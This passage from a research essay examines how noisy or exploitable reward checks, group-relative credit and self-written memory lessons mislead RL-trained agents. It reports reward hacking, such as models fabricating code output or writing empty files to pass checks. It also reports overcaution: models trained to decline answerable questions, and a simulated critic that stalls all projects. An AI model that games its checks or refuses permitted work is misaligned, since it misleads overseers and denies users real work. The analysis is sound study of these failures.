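| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the truth | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

Both words earned full reward, but "python" did far more damage to the model's arithmetic. When "Certainly" was rewarded, the model added the word to arithmetic that was mostly still correct, and its score fell by about 21 points. When "python" was rewarded, the model lost the skill because it began to write code, which it could not run, and made up the output. Once nearly every attempt contained the rewarded word, nearly every attempt passed, which left no difference in reward from which the model could learn arithmetic.

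Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, each used as the trigger in its own training run. The outcome depended largely on how often the untrained model used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. "Reason step by" was common and usually went with wrong answers. The model rewarded for it ended up repeating its instructions and got about 2% of questions right. "Let me verify" also went with wrong answers but was rarer. It disappeared during training, and the model reached 89% accuracy.

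The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how much harm it did. One comparison used a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the true answer and another that accepted them on one side only. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but did more harm, apparently because it trained the model to answer consistently too high or consistently too low.

An export agent could have the same problem. Suppose the reward check passes any run that leaves a file on disk, and the agent writes an empty file in 1% of runs, so the check is wrong 1% of the time at first. An empty file always passes, so writing one earns about +0.25 on average, more than the +0.15 for calling A. If the agent keeps trying it, training will make it more common, and the check's error rate will rise with it. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) shows that the bias in the update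 is at most proportional to the share of the policy's own steps on which the checker is wrong, and here that share can rise from 1% to nearly 100%.

Models do not always learn to exploit systematic errors, however. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 programming tasks using their original tests, which accept some wrong programs every time. A second set of runs used much more thorough tests. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the wrongly accepted programs contained real bugs. But on new tasks, the two groups of models differed by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 400 training steps, which suggests that the model was rewarded for mistakes it already made and had not learned to exploit the tests. Larger models or longer training might give a different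 result.

### Where the index stops working

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty reward checkers and found that the kind of error a checker makes affects training more than how often it errs. Random errors usually just slow learning. Errors that a policy can trigger may halt or reverse learning, including when the checker is a language model. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit usually reduce accuracy gradually or do bounded damage.

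Even when errors are random, J does not fully predict the results of training. In one study in the review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without noise, even though J was only 0.2. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although a J of 0.4 should only have slowed learning. J describes only the checker, not the model being trained. Some Qwen models even improve on mathematics tests when trained on random rewards, for which J is zero.

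How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual verdicts reduced one model's performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups reduced it by less than 2. Sakib gives a possible reason. If eight runs are all correct and the grader fails one by mistake, that run receives a score of −2.47 and the other seven receive +0.35 each. If the grader fails all eight, the rewards are equal and no run receives any credit. When each correct run had a 10% chance of being failed by mistake, 56% of Sakib's all-correct groups contained meaningless differences in credit. Agents trained with these errors still completed 88.0% of clean test tasks, compared with 89.9% for agents trained with an accurate grader.

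Many of the reassuring results assume that errors are independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the analysis by Rad and colleagues and several proposed corrections make this assumption. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on attempts at the same question, though the question's difficulty may partly explain it. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) object that practical checkers usually follow fixed rules, so their errors do not behave like random flips. When they replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with an average loss of 9.8 points when every reference answer was wrong.

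Most of this evidence comes from single answers to mathematics and coding questions. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents on long tasks. Sakib's experiment begins to address this, but it used one small model and simulated faults.

### Conditions for luck to wash out

Together, the calculations and experiments suggest five conditions under which luck leaves no lasting mark on a policy.

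- The learner has enough samples of each decision. Thirty runs may settle a choice between tools that differ by 30 percentage points, but a choice worth two points can need 10,000. An agent on long tasks rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it must also generalise correctly from similar ones. Where samples are too few, superstitious habits can form.
- Credit is linear in the result, meaning that each extra unit of result adds the same amount of credit. Otherwise, two actions with the same average result can earn different average credit because one is riskier, which can teach caution or gambling. Dividing by a group's standard deviation is not linear, and it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard tasks, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows.
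- The policy cannot influence the errors. An outage is equally likely however the agent words its final message. A judge's opinion of the run may not be, and an agent can then learn to make its last steps look blameless or to exploit the judge in other ways.
- Earlier luck does not steer later sampling. An agent that drops A after a few unlucky failures stops collecting the evidence that would correct its mistake. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, prove that some fast learning methods can settle permanently on a worse action in this way, even with updates that are right on average.
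- The measured result includes the harms that matter. Suppose a third tool exports successfully 95% of the time but corrupts the customer database once in 1,000 runs. If the reward covers only the export, training will prefer this tool to A, and no number of runs will correct the preference. If the reward also subtracts 100 for a corrupted database, the tool's average falls to 0.85, below A's 0.90. Even then, an agent that tries the tool 500 times has a 61% chance of never seeing the harm.

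## Superstitious habits and false lessons

A learner with little experience can mistake coincidence for cause. In 1948 B. F. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where food arrived every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise between deliveries, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner proposed that each bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when food arrived, so it was probably doing the same thing at the next delivery. He compared the habits to superstitions.

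John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded the birds' behaviour second by second. The pigeons did various things early in each interval, but nearly all of them pecked as the next food delivery approached. Accidental rewards should have given different birds different habits. At first, the birds usually had their heads in the food opening when food came, so accidental rewards should have strengthened that behaviour, but pecking replaced it. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the regular arrival of food brings out behaviour that pigeons are already disposed to show. Their result suggests a rough test for superstition. Habits that come from accidental reward should vary between learners, so a habit that all learners share probably has another cause.

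The test gives mixed results for the game-playing agents in *"Superstition" in the Network* (Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019), which were trained on games designed to mislead them. In one game, the agent can give 3 points to a banker, who returns 5 after 30 time steps. All five agents learned to invest, run to a corner on the far side of the board, wait there until the banker returned, and run back to invest again. They would have earned more by waiting beside him.

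The run took about as long as the investment took to pay out, so the agents seem to have learned that investing and then touching the far corner brings points. All the agents had this habit, and it had a cause in the game, because they could use the distance to judge when payment was due. The choice of corner looks like an accident of training, since some agents always ran to the top one and others to the bottom one. The agents averaged 69.6 points, while the best of six planning programs, which could simulate the game's future, averaged 190.1. The detour explains only part of this gap, since the agents had also given up on two other bankers.

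### How useless steps earn credit

Group-relative training of a language-model agent gives every step of a run the same score, so it can reward a useless step no matter when the step occurs. Suppose the export agent lists the files in an unrelated folder, mistypes the destination, corrects it, calls tool A and succeeds. If other runs in the group failed, the file listing and the typing error receive as much positive credit as the call to A.

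*Credit Where It Matters* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run by an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. The agent had to read three calendars and save a suitable meeting time to a file. It wrote the file, read it back, deleted it, wrote a new version, read that, and later wrote to the file again. This run was one of two in its group of four that succeeded, so every step received a credit of +1.00, including those that produced and deleted the first draft.

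To find out which commands mattered in 51 correct reference solutions, the same researchers traced which commands' output reached the files that the final test reads. In the median solution, 57% of commands had a traceable link to the test, but among the 18 solutions with at least five commands, the median was only 18%. A command without a link may still be necessary. In one reference solution, the method gave no credit for installing a statistics package because the package went into a system folder that the tracer did not monitor. Reading back the first draft of the meeting file also got no credit, though it may have shown the agent why the draft had to be discarded.

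Another way to find incidental steps is to compare runs. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for identical steps in eight attempts at the same task and gives each one the average score of the runs it appears in. Two steps count as identical if the agent took the same action after the same recent history and got the same response. In a simulated household where the agent had to heat a cup, walking to a stove burner received a credit of 1.007 in one run, which averaging reduced to 0.008. In a failed run, walking to a countertop received −1.854, which averaging changed to 0.138. The paper describes steps like this one as neutral or necessary. Nearly all the credit and blame for these two steps had come from the rest of the run.

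This correction requires recurring steps, which are rare in open-ended work. Li, Cai and colleagues looked for repeated situations in their terminal tasks and found only 4 among 25 candidates, even in the two tasks that offered the most.

Even when situations recur, comparing a few runs can mislead. GiGPO, an extension of group-relative training, adds a second score to each step by comparing it with steps that other runs took from the same situation. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to cool a pot and put it on a stove. In four runs, the agent washed the pot in the sink, which does nothing to cool it. One of these runs succeeded because of what the agent did later. GiGPO gave the washing a credit of 4.13 in that run and −0.74 in each of the other three, so the irrelevant action received an average of +0.48. The paper's method gives less weight to such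 comparisons when the results vary mainly for reasons other than the action. This changed the credits to 0.86 and −0.56, and the average to −0.21.

The other example shows the opposite mistake. In two runs in a simulated shop, the agent correctly selected the flavour the customer wanted and completed the purchase. One run took 8 steps, while the other visited more pages and took 23. GiGPO discounts rewards that arrive later, so it gave the same correct click +3.33 in the shorter run and −1.51 in the longer one. Discounting discourages detours, but it also penalises good steps that came before them.

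The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their methods. The numbers describe credit during training and do not show that any agent later washed pots needlessly.

### When more runs remove a habit

A step that has no effect on the result appears in successes and failures alike, so over many runs its credit averages zero. Whether training removes the habit then depends on the size of any penalty for taking the step.

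Suppose the export agent always calls A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and in half of its runs it lists an unrelated folder first. If the listing lowers the success rate to 89%, for example by using up time, training discourages the listing. This effect is weak compared with the noise from ordinary failures, so it takes about 14,400 runs for the average update to be two standard errors from zero. If the listing lowers the success rate by only 0.1 percentage points, it takes about 1.4 million runs.

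If listing the folder carries no penalty, more training will not reliably remove the habit, and its frequency will drift by chance. With a learning rate of 0.1, the log-odds of listing the folder drift by a little under 1.5 over 10,000 runs, enough to move the habit from half of runs to about 80% or 20%. The drift slows near either extreme because training then has few runs of the other kind for comparison, so an agent that has drifted into always listing the folder will tend to keep doing it. This is the closest equivalent in policy-gradient training to Skinner's account of his pigeons. It follows from the mathematics, but none of the studies above measured it in a trained language-model agent.

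Designers can stop the drift by penalising every step. In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to analyse satellite data with a reward of 10 for a correct answer, minus 0.1 for each turn and 0.25 for each error. When every run in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only by these deductions, so the deductions determine all the credit. But a fixed penalty per turn is the same for a pointless listing and a sensible check.

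Unlike a harmless detour, an error that the agent later repairs usually does some harm. Ouyang and colleagues warn that rewarding whole runs could teach agents to make such errors on purpose. Their experiments show that the danger depends on the kind of training.

In one study, small models first learned to imitate 1,200 successful runs by a larger model, many of which contained errors and repairs. Some imitated everything, while others saw the errors but were not trained to reproduce them. On 176 new tasks, the second method reduced the share of turns that caused an error from 36.9% to 31.6% in a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 23.7% to 18.0% in an 8-billion-parameter one. Models that imitated only flawless runs had error rates above 57%, apparently because they had never seen how to recover.

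Imitating only successful runs teaches errors because it treats every step in those runs as good and uses no failed runs for comparison. Suppose an agent mistypes a path in 40% of its runs, and doing so lowers its chance of success from 90% to 45%. The mistake then appears in 25% of its successful runs. An agent trained to imitate those runs makes the mistake less often than before, but still learns to make it. A harmless habit is as common in successful runs as in all runs, so imitation leaves its frequency unchanged.

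Reinforcement learning also uses failed runs. Ouyang and colleagues started from the 4-billion-parameter model, which had an error rate of 31.6%, and applied ordinary group-relative training, which rewarded only the final answer and gave every step the same credit. The error rate fell by about two-thirds, to 10.3%, and the average run shortened from 17.4 turns to 11.7. Errors earned credit in successful runs, but they presumably earned more blame in failed ones. A more elaborate version used the richer reward and withheld credit from errors in successful runs and blame from repairs. Its error rate was 6.1%, compared with 7.7% without this withholding.

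### Rewards that carry no information

Assigning rewards at random during training is the direct counterpart of Skinner's schedule. The rewards are then unrelated to the model's answers, so the expected update should be zero. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Random rewards still raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

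Other model families, such as Llama, gained little or nothing from random rewards. The Qwen model that Rad and colleagues trained on coding problems also barely improved when the verdicts were uninformative. The large gain therefore needs an explanation specific to the model or the test, and researchers have proposed three.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how far a round of updates can move a token's probability, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Training ignores any push that would move the probability further past a limit. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach its lower limit of 0.72 but not its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore blocks some of the random downward pushes but none of the upward ones, so likely tokens become more likely even though the rewards are random.

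One behaviour this could amplify in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was reasoning by writing Python code without running it. Answers with code were more often right, and their share rose from about 65% to over 90% during training. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also from 2025, Mingqi Wu and colleagues proposed contamination as another explanation. Qwen2.5 models could complete many MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first part, which suggests that the questions were in their training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards brought steady improvement. Random rewards may thus have made the model better at recalling answers it had already seen. This is compatible with the first explanation, since clipping could have strengthened the recall.

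A third account, in *Exploration vs Exploitation* by Peter Chen and colleagues, emphasises the model's strength. If a model already answers most questions correctly, random rewards fall mostly on correct answers and do less damage than they would in a weak model. The paper also argues that clipping makes a model's output more predictable but that this alone does not improve it, and that contamination cannot explain every gain.

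None of these explanations fits Skinner's account well. Accidental reward should give each training run different arbitrary habits, with no reason for them to help. Clipping would instead strengthen whatever the starting model already did most, in every run, much as Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons all ended up pecking. It could entrench a useless habit, but only because that habit was common before training. If contamination is responsible, the model recalled more but acquired no new habit. If the strength of the model matters most, the rewarded steps were largely ones that lead to correct answers, so keeping them is not superstitious even though the rewards were meaningless.

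### A lesson from one unlucky run

Nakayashiki found that agents that write lessons for themselves can go wrong after a single run. The experiment used two tools and a full log of their past results, and Nakayashiki published the analysis plan before running it in October 2026. The previous run in each task had four scripted versions, in which the agent called either the better or the worse tool and the call either succeeded or failed. The failures were temporary faults, such as an unavailable server.

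The models wrote a lesson from each version, using ReasoningBank's instructions. Each fresh session then read either that lesson, an irrelevant note, or a lesson written from the opposite outcome before choosing a tool for the next run. The log and the previous result stayed the same across these conditions, to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the failure itself.

After the better tool failed by chance, a lesson written from that failure raised the rate at which models chose the worse tool from 0.4% to 11.6%. A lesson written from a success left the rate at 0.4%. Neither news of the failure nor the lesson was enough to mislead the models on its own, since sessions that read the same lesson after a success chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The experiment cannot show whether the lesson's advice caused the increase or whether hearing about the failure twice was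 enough. Testing a memory item that only restated the failure would have helped to settle this.

Some of these choices were not clear mistakes. The effect was much larger when the log did not include the fact that failures were independent, which made a continuing fault a reasonable inference. But models that were shown the same failure with an irrelevant note almost always stayed with the better tool. Every observation in the lesson was already in the log, but the models were told only that the lesson came from earlier runs and may have treated it as evidence from wider experience.

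The lessons were often sensible. Qwen 3.8 Max advised that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this advice to the first call of a new run and chose the worse tool. Grok 4.7 wrote that an agent should not choose a tool "from long-run averages alone". By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure in about eight runs was "expected variance" and recommended keeping the better tool. Nakayashiki prints three lessons that misled their readers. In all three cases, the reader took advice about recovering within a run as a reason to start the next run differently. It is unknown how common this was among the other lessons.

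Checking whether a lesson mentions the worse tool would not have detected the problem. Two thirds of Claude Opus 5.5's relevant lessons named that tool, but the model never chose it, whereas Grok 4.7 chose it 10.5% of the time even though none of its relevant lessons named it. Lessons misled both Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, although these models almost always resisted direct orders. When the memory item was a bare instruction to use the worse tool on every run, Kimi K3 never obeyed and Grok 4.7 obeyed in 4 of 1,024 cases.

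Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4% of the time when they had read the lesson and 0.3% when they had read the irrelevant note. The estimated net effect was 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.1 to 0.5). DeepSeek V4 Pro was a possible exception. It chose the worse tool again in 8 of 256 tasks after reading the lesson and in none after reading the irrelevant note.

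One reason for the difference may be that ReasoningBank instructs the model, after a failure, to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something was wrong. After a success, any advice to keep using the worse tool contradicts the log. The scripted runs also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one. An agent without a reliable log might well learn from a lucky success, but Nakayashiki did not test that.

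### Two changes to the instructions

Nakayashiki tried two ways of preventing false lessons. The first added three sentences to the instructions, telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as evidence by itself, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. Across the 11 models, this lowered the rate of worse choices after a chance failure from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second used the same instructions after successes as after failures and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change, which lowered the rate to 3.1%.

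| Model | Original lesson | Lesson after advice to judge the decision | Lesson from shared instructions | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
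| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Results varied widely around the average. Three models never chose the worse tool under these conditions, and neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Each model read only its own lessons, so the results do not show whether the vulnerable models were worse at writing lessons or at reading them. The shared instructions also changed two things at once, and either could explain their success.

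The experiment was an easy test of both changes because none of its failures was a sign of a lasting problem. A system that never learned from failures would have scored perfectly. If a tool had broken, an instruction to discount single outcomes or to leave things as they were might have delayed the switch to the other tool.

### Why lessons in memory do not average out

In reinforcement learning, a chance failure of tool A causes a small update towards tool B, and A's successes cause updates in the other direction. Written lessons do not offset each other in this way. They stay in memory as separate pieces of advice, and the agent may follow any of them. If A fails 10% of the time and the agent writes a lesson after every run of A, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the first 20 lessons comes from a failure.

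A written rule also usually omits how much evidence supports it. One more failure barely changes a long log, but advice to switch tools after an error reads the same whether it comes from one run or a thousand. A memory system could average out luck if it stored counts and updated them after each run. Otherwise, an early false lesson can limit the evidence the agent collects later.

In Nakayashiki's experiment, the lesson caused harm only when the agent had just heard of a failure. A false lesson might therefore stay in memory without effect through many successful runs, then mislead the agent after the next failure. The experiment tested one lesson and one choice, so it cannot show whether such effects persist or build up.

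Research on working memory systems suggests that false lessons can spread, though it does not isolate luck as the cause. Nakayashiki cites several examples from 2025 and 2026. Mohammad Asadolahi and colleagues studied agents that must score their own past runs without correct answers to consult. The agents gave inflated scores to runs that had gone wrong and later reused those runs as examples. More experience does not correct this error, because an agent that misjudges one run will tend to misjudge similar ones. Choosing the highest-scored examples can make the problem worse, since a high score may reflect an overgenerous assessment rather than a good run.

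Zidi Xiong and colleagues found that agents follow retrieved experiences closely, so errors in memory easily carry over into new runs. Qinyuan Ye and colleagues repeatedly trained two memory-based agents and shuffled the order of their tasks. The results varied widely, as one would expect if early lessons affect what an agent later does and learns. They also found that evaluator mistakes had created false memories, so not all of the false lessons came from chance failures.

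The same can happen when an agent revises its own software instead of its notes. Su Wang and colleagues found that models asked to improve an agent's tools and instructions added safeguards against failures that had never occurred. One condition that led to this was a prompt that presupposed failures, much like ReasoningBank's instructions after an unsuccessful run. Zhijie Wei and colleagues point out that a revision can also be adopted because of one lucky run. Shiding Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to learning from one agent's runs in isolation. With nothing to compare a failure to, the agent cannot tell bad luck from a misunderstanding of the task.

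## Excess caution and gambling

Luck can also change how much risk an agent takes. In Nakayashiki's experiment, lessons from chance failures turned models away from the better tool, while lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. That pattern favours caution, but other ways of turning results into credit teach an agent to gamble. An agent is too cautious if it rejects a risky option worth more on average than the safe one, and it gambles if it accepts a risky option worth less. Both definitions assume that the values include every harm that matters, so an agent that avoids a tool because its failures do serious harm is not being too cautious.

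### Giving up after a bad start

Suppose the export agent has an old tool known to work half the time, and a developer adds a new one that works 60% of the time. If the agent tries the new tool once and drops it for good after a failure, it will abandon the better tool 40% of the time and never collect the runs that would correct the mistake. The opposite error doesn't last. If the new tool worked only 40% of the time but succeeded on the first try, the agent would keep using it and soon notice the failures.

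The organisation theorist James March showed in 1996 that simple trial-and-error learners can become risk-averse in this way. In 2001 he and Jerker Denrell named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too.

An agent that tries the new tool ten times and drops it if fewer than half the tries succeed makes the wrong choice 17% of the time. With 100 tries and the same rule, the error rate falls to about 2%. Checking after every run is worse. An agent that drops the tool as soon as failures outnumber successes will eventually drop it in two cases out of three, because even a good tool often fails more than it succeeds early on.

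Learners can underestimate an option even if they only sample it less after poor results, without abandoning it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who samples an option twice. Its payoffs average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above 0, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one more. The learner's expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners finish with an average below 0. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after ten more samples, but a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more. With a standard deviation of 5, the bias is five times as large, so learners underestimate the most variable options most.

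Using Bayes' rule removes only part of the problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' beliefs are right on average, but that more than half of the learners still end up with estimates that are too low if distributions are normal and good early results lead them to take more samples. Their caution may be sensible. Suppose the new tool is equally likely to work 60% or 40% of the time, and the old tool works 50% of the time. After one failure, the new tool's expected success rate is 48%, so an agent with one export left should use the old tool. An agent with thousands left should try the new tool again, because another attempt loses only 0.02 successful exports on average and might lead the agent to a success rate 10 percentage points higher on all the rest.

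Algorithms that keep trying every option can still record biased estimates. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, studied algorithms that choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. One standard algorithm, UCB1, keeps returning to rarely tried options because it adds a bonus to their estimates, but it still underestimates them on average. Relative to the ordinary sampling error, the bias shrinks so slowly that going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 runs removes only about 29% of it, although it is much smaller for an option that is the single best. More exploration reduces the bias but also lowers the reward. UCB1 can still choose well despite the bias, but an agent that later reads its log will see estimates that are slightly too low for the less-used tools.

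An agent trained with ordinary policy gradients rarely abandons a tool after one failure. If the agent uses both tools equally and the learning rate is 0.1, a failure of the new tool lowers the chance of choosing it from 50% to 49.3%. The hot stove effect becomes a serious risk when updates are much larger, or when a written lesson rules out a tool at once.

### Blame that outweighs credit

An agent can also become too cautious even with plenty of evidence. Suppose a safe option always gives a reward of 0.5, and a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The risky option is better because its average reward is 0.6. If the scoring rule counts a failure as −0.5 instead of 0, the risky option's average credit falls to 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, and training will favour the safe one. Any penalty above 0.25 has this effect, however many runs the agent learns from.

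A judge can create the same imbalance without an explicit penalty if failures lower its scores more than successes raise them. When results pull the scores equally strongly in both directions, the errors cancel over many runs. But suppose the risky option works 60% of the time, and a judge correctly scores it 0.6 after a success but halves the score to 0.3 after a failure. The average score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, so the safe option again scores higher.

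To discourage language models from making things up, developers may give 1 point for a correct answer, subtract λ points for a wrong one and give nothing for declining to answer. Answering then has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% when λ = 3. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training under this rule can make a model so cautious that it declines to answer almost everything.

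Suppose a model gets easy questions right 90% of the time and hard ones 20% of the time, and is asked equal numbers of each. With λ = 3, answering gains an average of 0.6 points on easy questions and loses an average of 2.2 on hard ones, for an overall average loss of 0.8. If the model could adjust its probability of answering separately for each question, it would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the hard ones. But if one internal setting affects both kinds, the losses on hard questions also make the model decline easy ones.

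The model can then get stuck declining to answer. It learns whether answering earns reward only when it answers, so the size of the update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should make the model answer more often again, but the same factor weakens the penalty's effect. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

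Che and colleagues observed this in trained language models. Within ten training steps, the models stopped answering questions they could demonstrably still solve. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both the push from the reward and the pull towards the original model had fallen to zero on those questions. A 7-billion-parameter model later began to recover, as the theory predicts, but this was a single run. The experiments are direct evidence that lopsided blame can make a trained model too cautious, although they tested question answering rather than long agent tasks.

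Rewarding a model for declining to answer doesn't always make it too cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), one of several attempts to give credit for "I don't know", reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

Group-relative training can encourage a model to guess despite a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model declines in seven of eight attempts and answers in the other. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the answer a score of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 point or 100. The penalty is in effect always 1, so training favours any answer that is more likely to be right than wrong. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should decline unless it is at least 82% sure, but Che and colleagues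 show that training pushes a model that rarely answers to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure.

### Fifty years of pilot projects

Scoring can favour caution even when the models' weights don't change. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) used language models to simulate a technology company through nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In each period, models playing different departments proposed strategies, a critic attacked the proposals and a board chose one. A judge then scored the decision and wrote lessons for the next period. For the first six periods, the judge compared the decision with what had actually happened.

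In one of the four simulations, the critic kept its own memory and set numerical conditions for stopping each project. One condition stopped a project if fewer than three of ten support managers confirmed that a problem kept recurring. The board always accepted these conditions. The company ran small manual trials for fifty simulated years and never built a product, yet it had the highest average score for the historical periods, at 66.0 out of 100, compared with 60.0 to 65.0 for the other three companies. Ghosh calls this state a "caution attractor" and attributes it to the combination of a strong critic and a judge that penalised bold claims more than missed opportunities.

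The scoring rule accounts for much of the result. One of the judge's five scales rewarded decisions that showed no knowledge of later events, and a company that commits to little does well on it. On the other four scales combined, the cautious company comes last, averaging 51.3 out of 80, although the others are close, at 51.7 to 54.0.

Ghosh also warns that the same model played every role and judged the decisions. In the cautious company's simulation, a single session wrote the board's decisions and scored them. The later simulations probably had access to records of the first, so the four are not independent. None of them removed only the critic, which would have shown whether the critic caused the inaction.

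### Copying only the winners

An agent that learns by imitating only successful runs can pick up bad bets as well as mistakes. Among those runs, the probability of an action a is

P(a | success) = P(a) × q(a) / Σ P(b) × q(b)

P(a) is how often the old policy chose the action, q(a) is the action's success rate, and the sum covers every available action b. If the agent uses export tools A and B equally often, A accounts for 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60% of the successful runs. After a second round of copying, its share is 69%. Copying therefore shifts the policy towards the tool that succeeds more often, which is what the developers want as long as all failures are equally bad. But the model isn't trained on failed runs, so it can't learn from them that one tool's failure may waste a minute while another's deletes the data.

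Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how outcome-biased credit leads policies to gamble. They studied methods such as Decision Transformer, which learn from recorded runs to predict the action that goes with a given return. After training, a developer specifies a high return and the agent takes the action the model predicts.

In their example, the recorded agent chose each of three actions a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half of the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is also a losing gamble but never pays exactly 1. When a developer asks for a return of 1, the model imitates the runs that received 1, and the formula gives the share of those runs that took the losing gamble:

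(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3

The model therefore gambles a third of the time, and its expected return is 1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17, although a guaranteed return of 1 was available. More records would only make the estimate of the one-third share more precise, so the method fails even with infinite data.

Paster and colleagues then compared three methods on this task and two games, with scores scaled so that the best possible average is 1.

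| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL estimates the average return of each action. ESPER, the paper's own method, groups runs by what the agent did and replaces each run's return with the group's average. Both solved the gambling example, but CQL did worse than Decision Transformer at Connect Four, so estimating averages has its own difficulties. The problem had not shown up in most earlier tests because they involved little chance, and without chance, what worked once will work again.

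Collecting new runs and copying the winners again would fix the problem in the gambling example. The losing gamble's share would fall from 1/3 to 1/5 and then to 1/9, because the sure option succeeds more often. But repetition does harm when the dangerous option has the higher success rate. For example, a tool that works 95% of the time and otherwise deletes the data will gradually replace one that works 90% of the time and fails harmlessly.

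### Pass marks

A pass mark can also cause a bad gamble to receive more reward than a reliable result. Suppose a judge scores the quality of a program from 0 to 1, but training gives a reward of 1 for scores of at least 0.8 and 0 for lower scores. A safe approach that always scores 0.7 gets no reward. A risky approach that scores 0.9 in 30% of runs and 0 in the others gets an average reward of 0.3. Training therefore favors the risky approach, even though its average quality is 0.27, compared with 0.7 for the safe one.

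The same pass mark rewards caution in an agent that can already reach it. An approach that always scores 0.85 earns the full reward. An approach that scores 1.0 in 80% of runs and 0.7 in the rest has a higher average quality, 0.94, but earns an average reward of only 0.8. Training raises the probability of reaching the mark, so it favours variable results for an agent below the mark and steady results for one above it.

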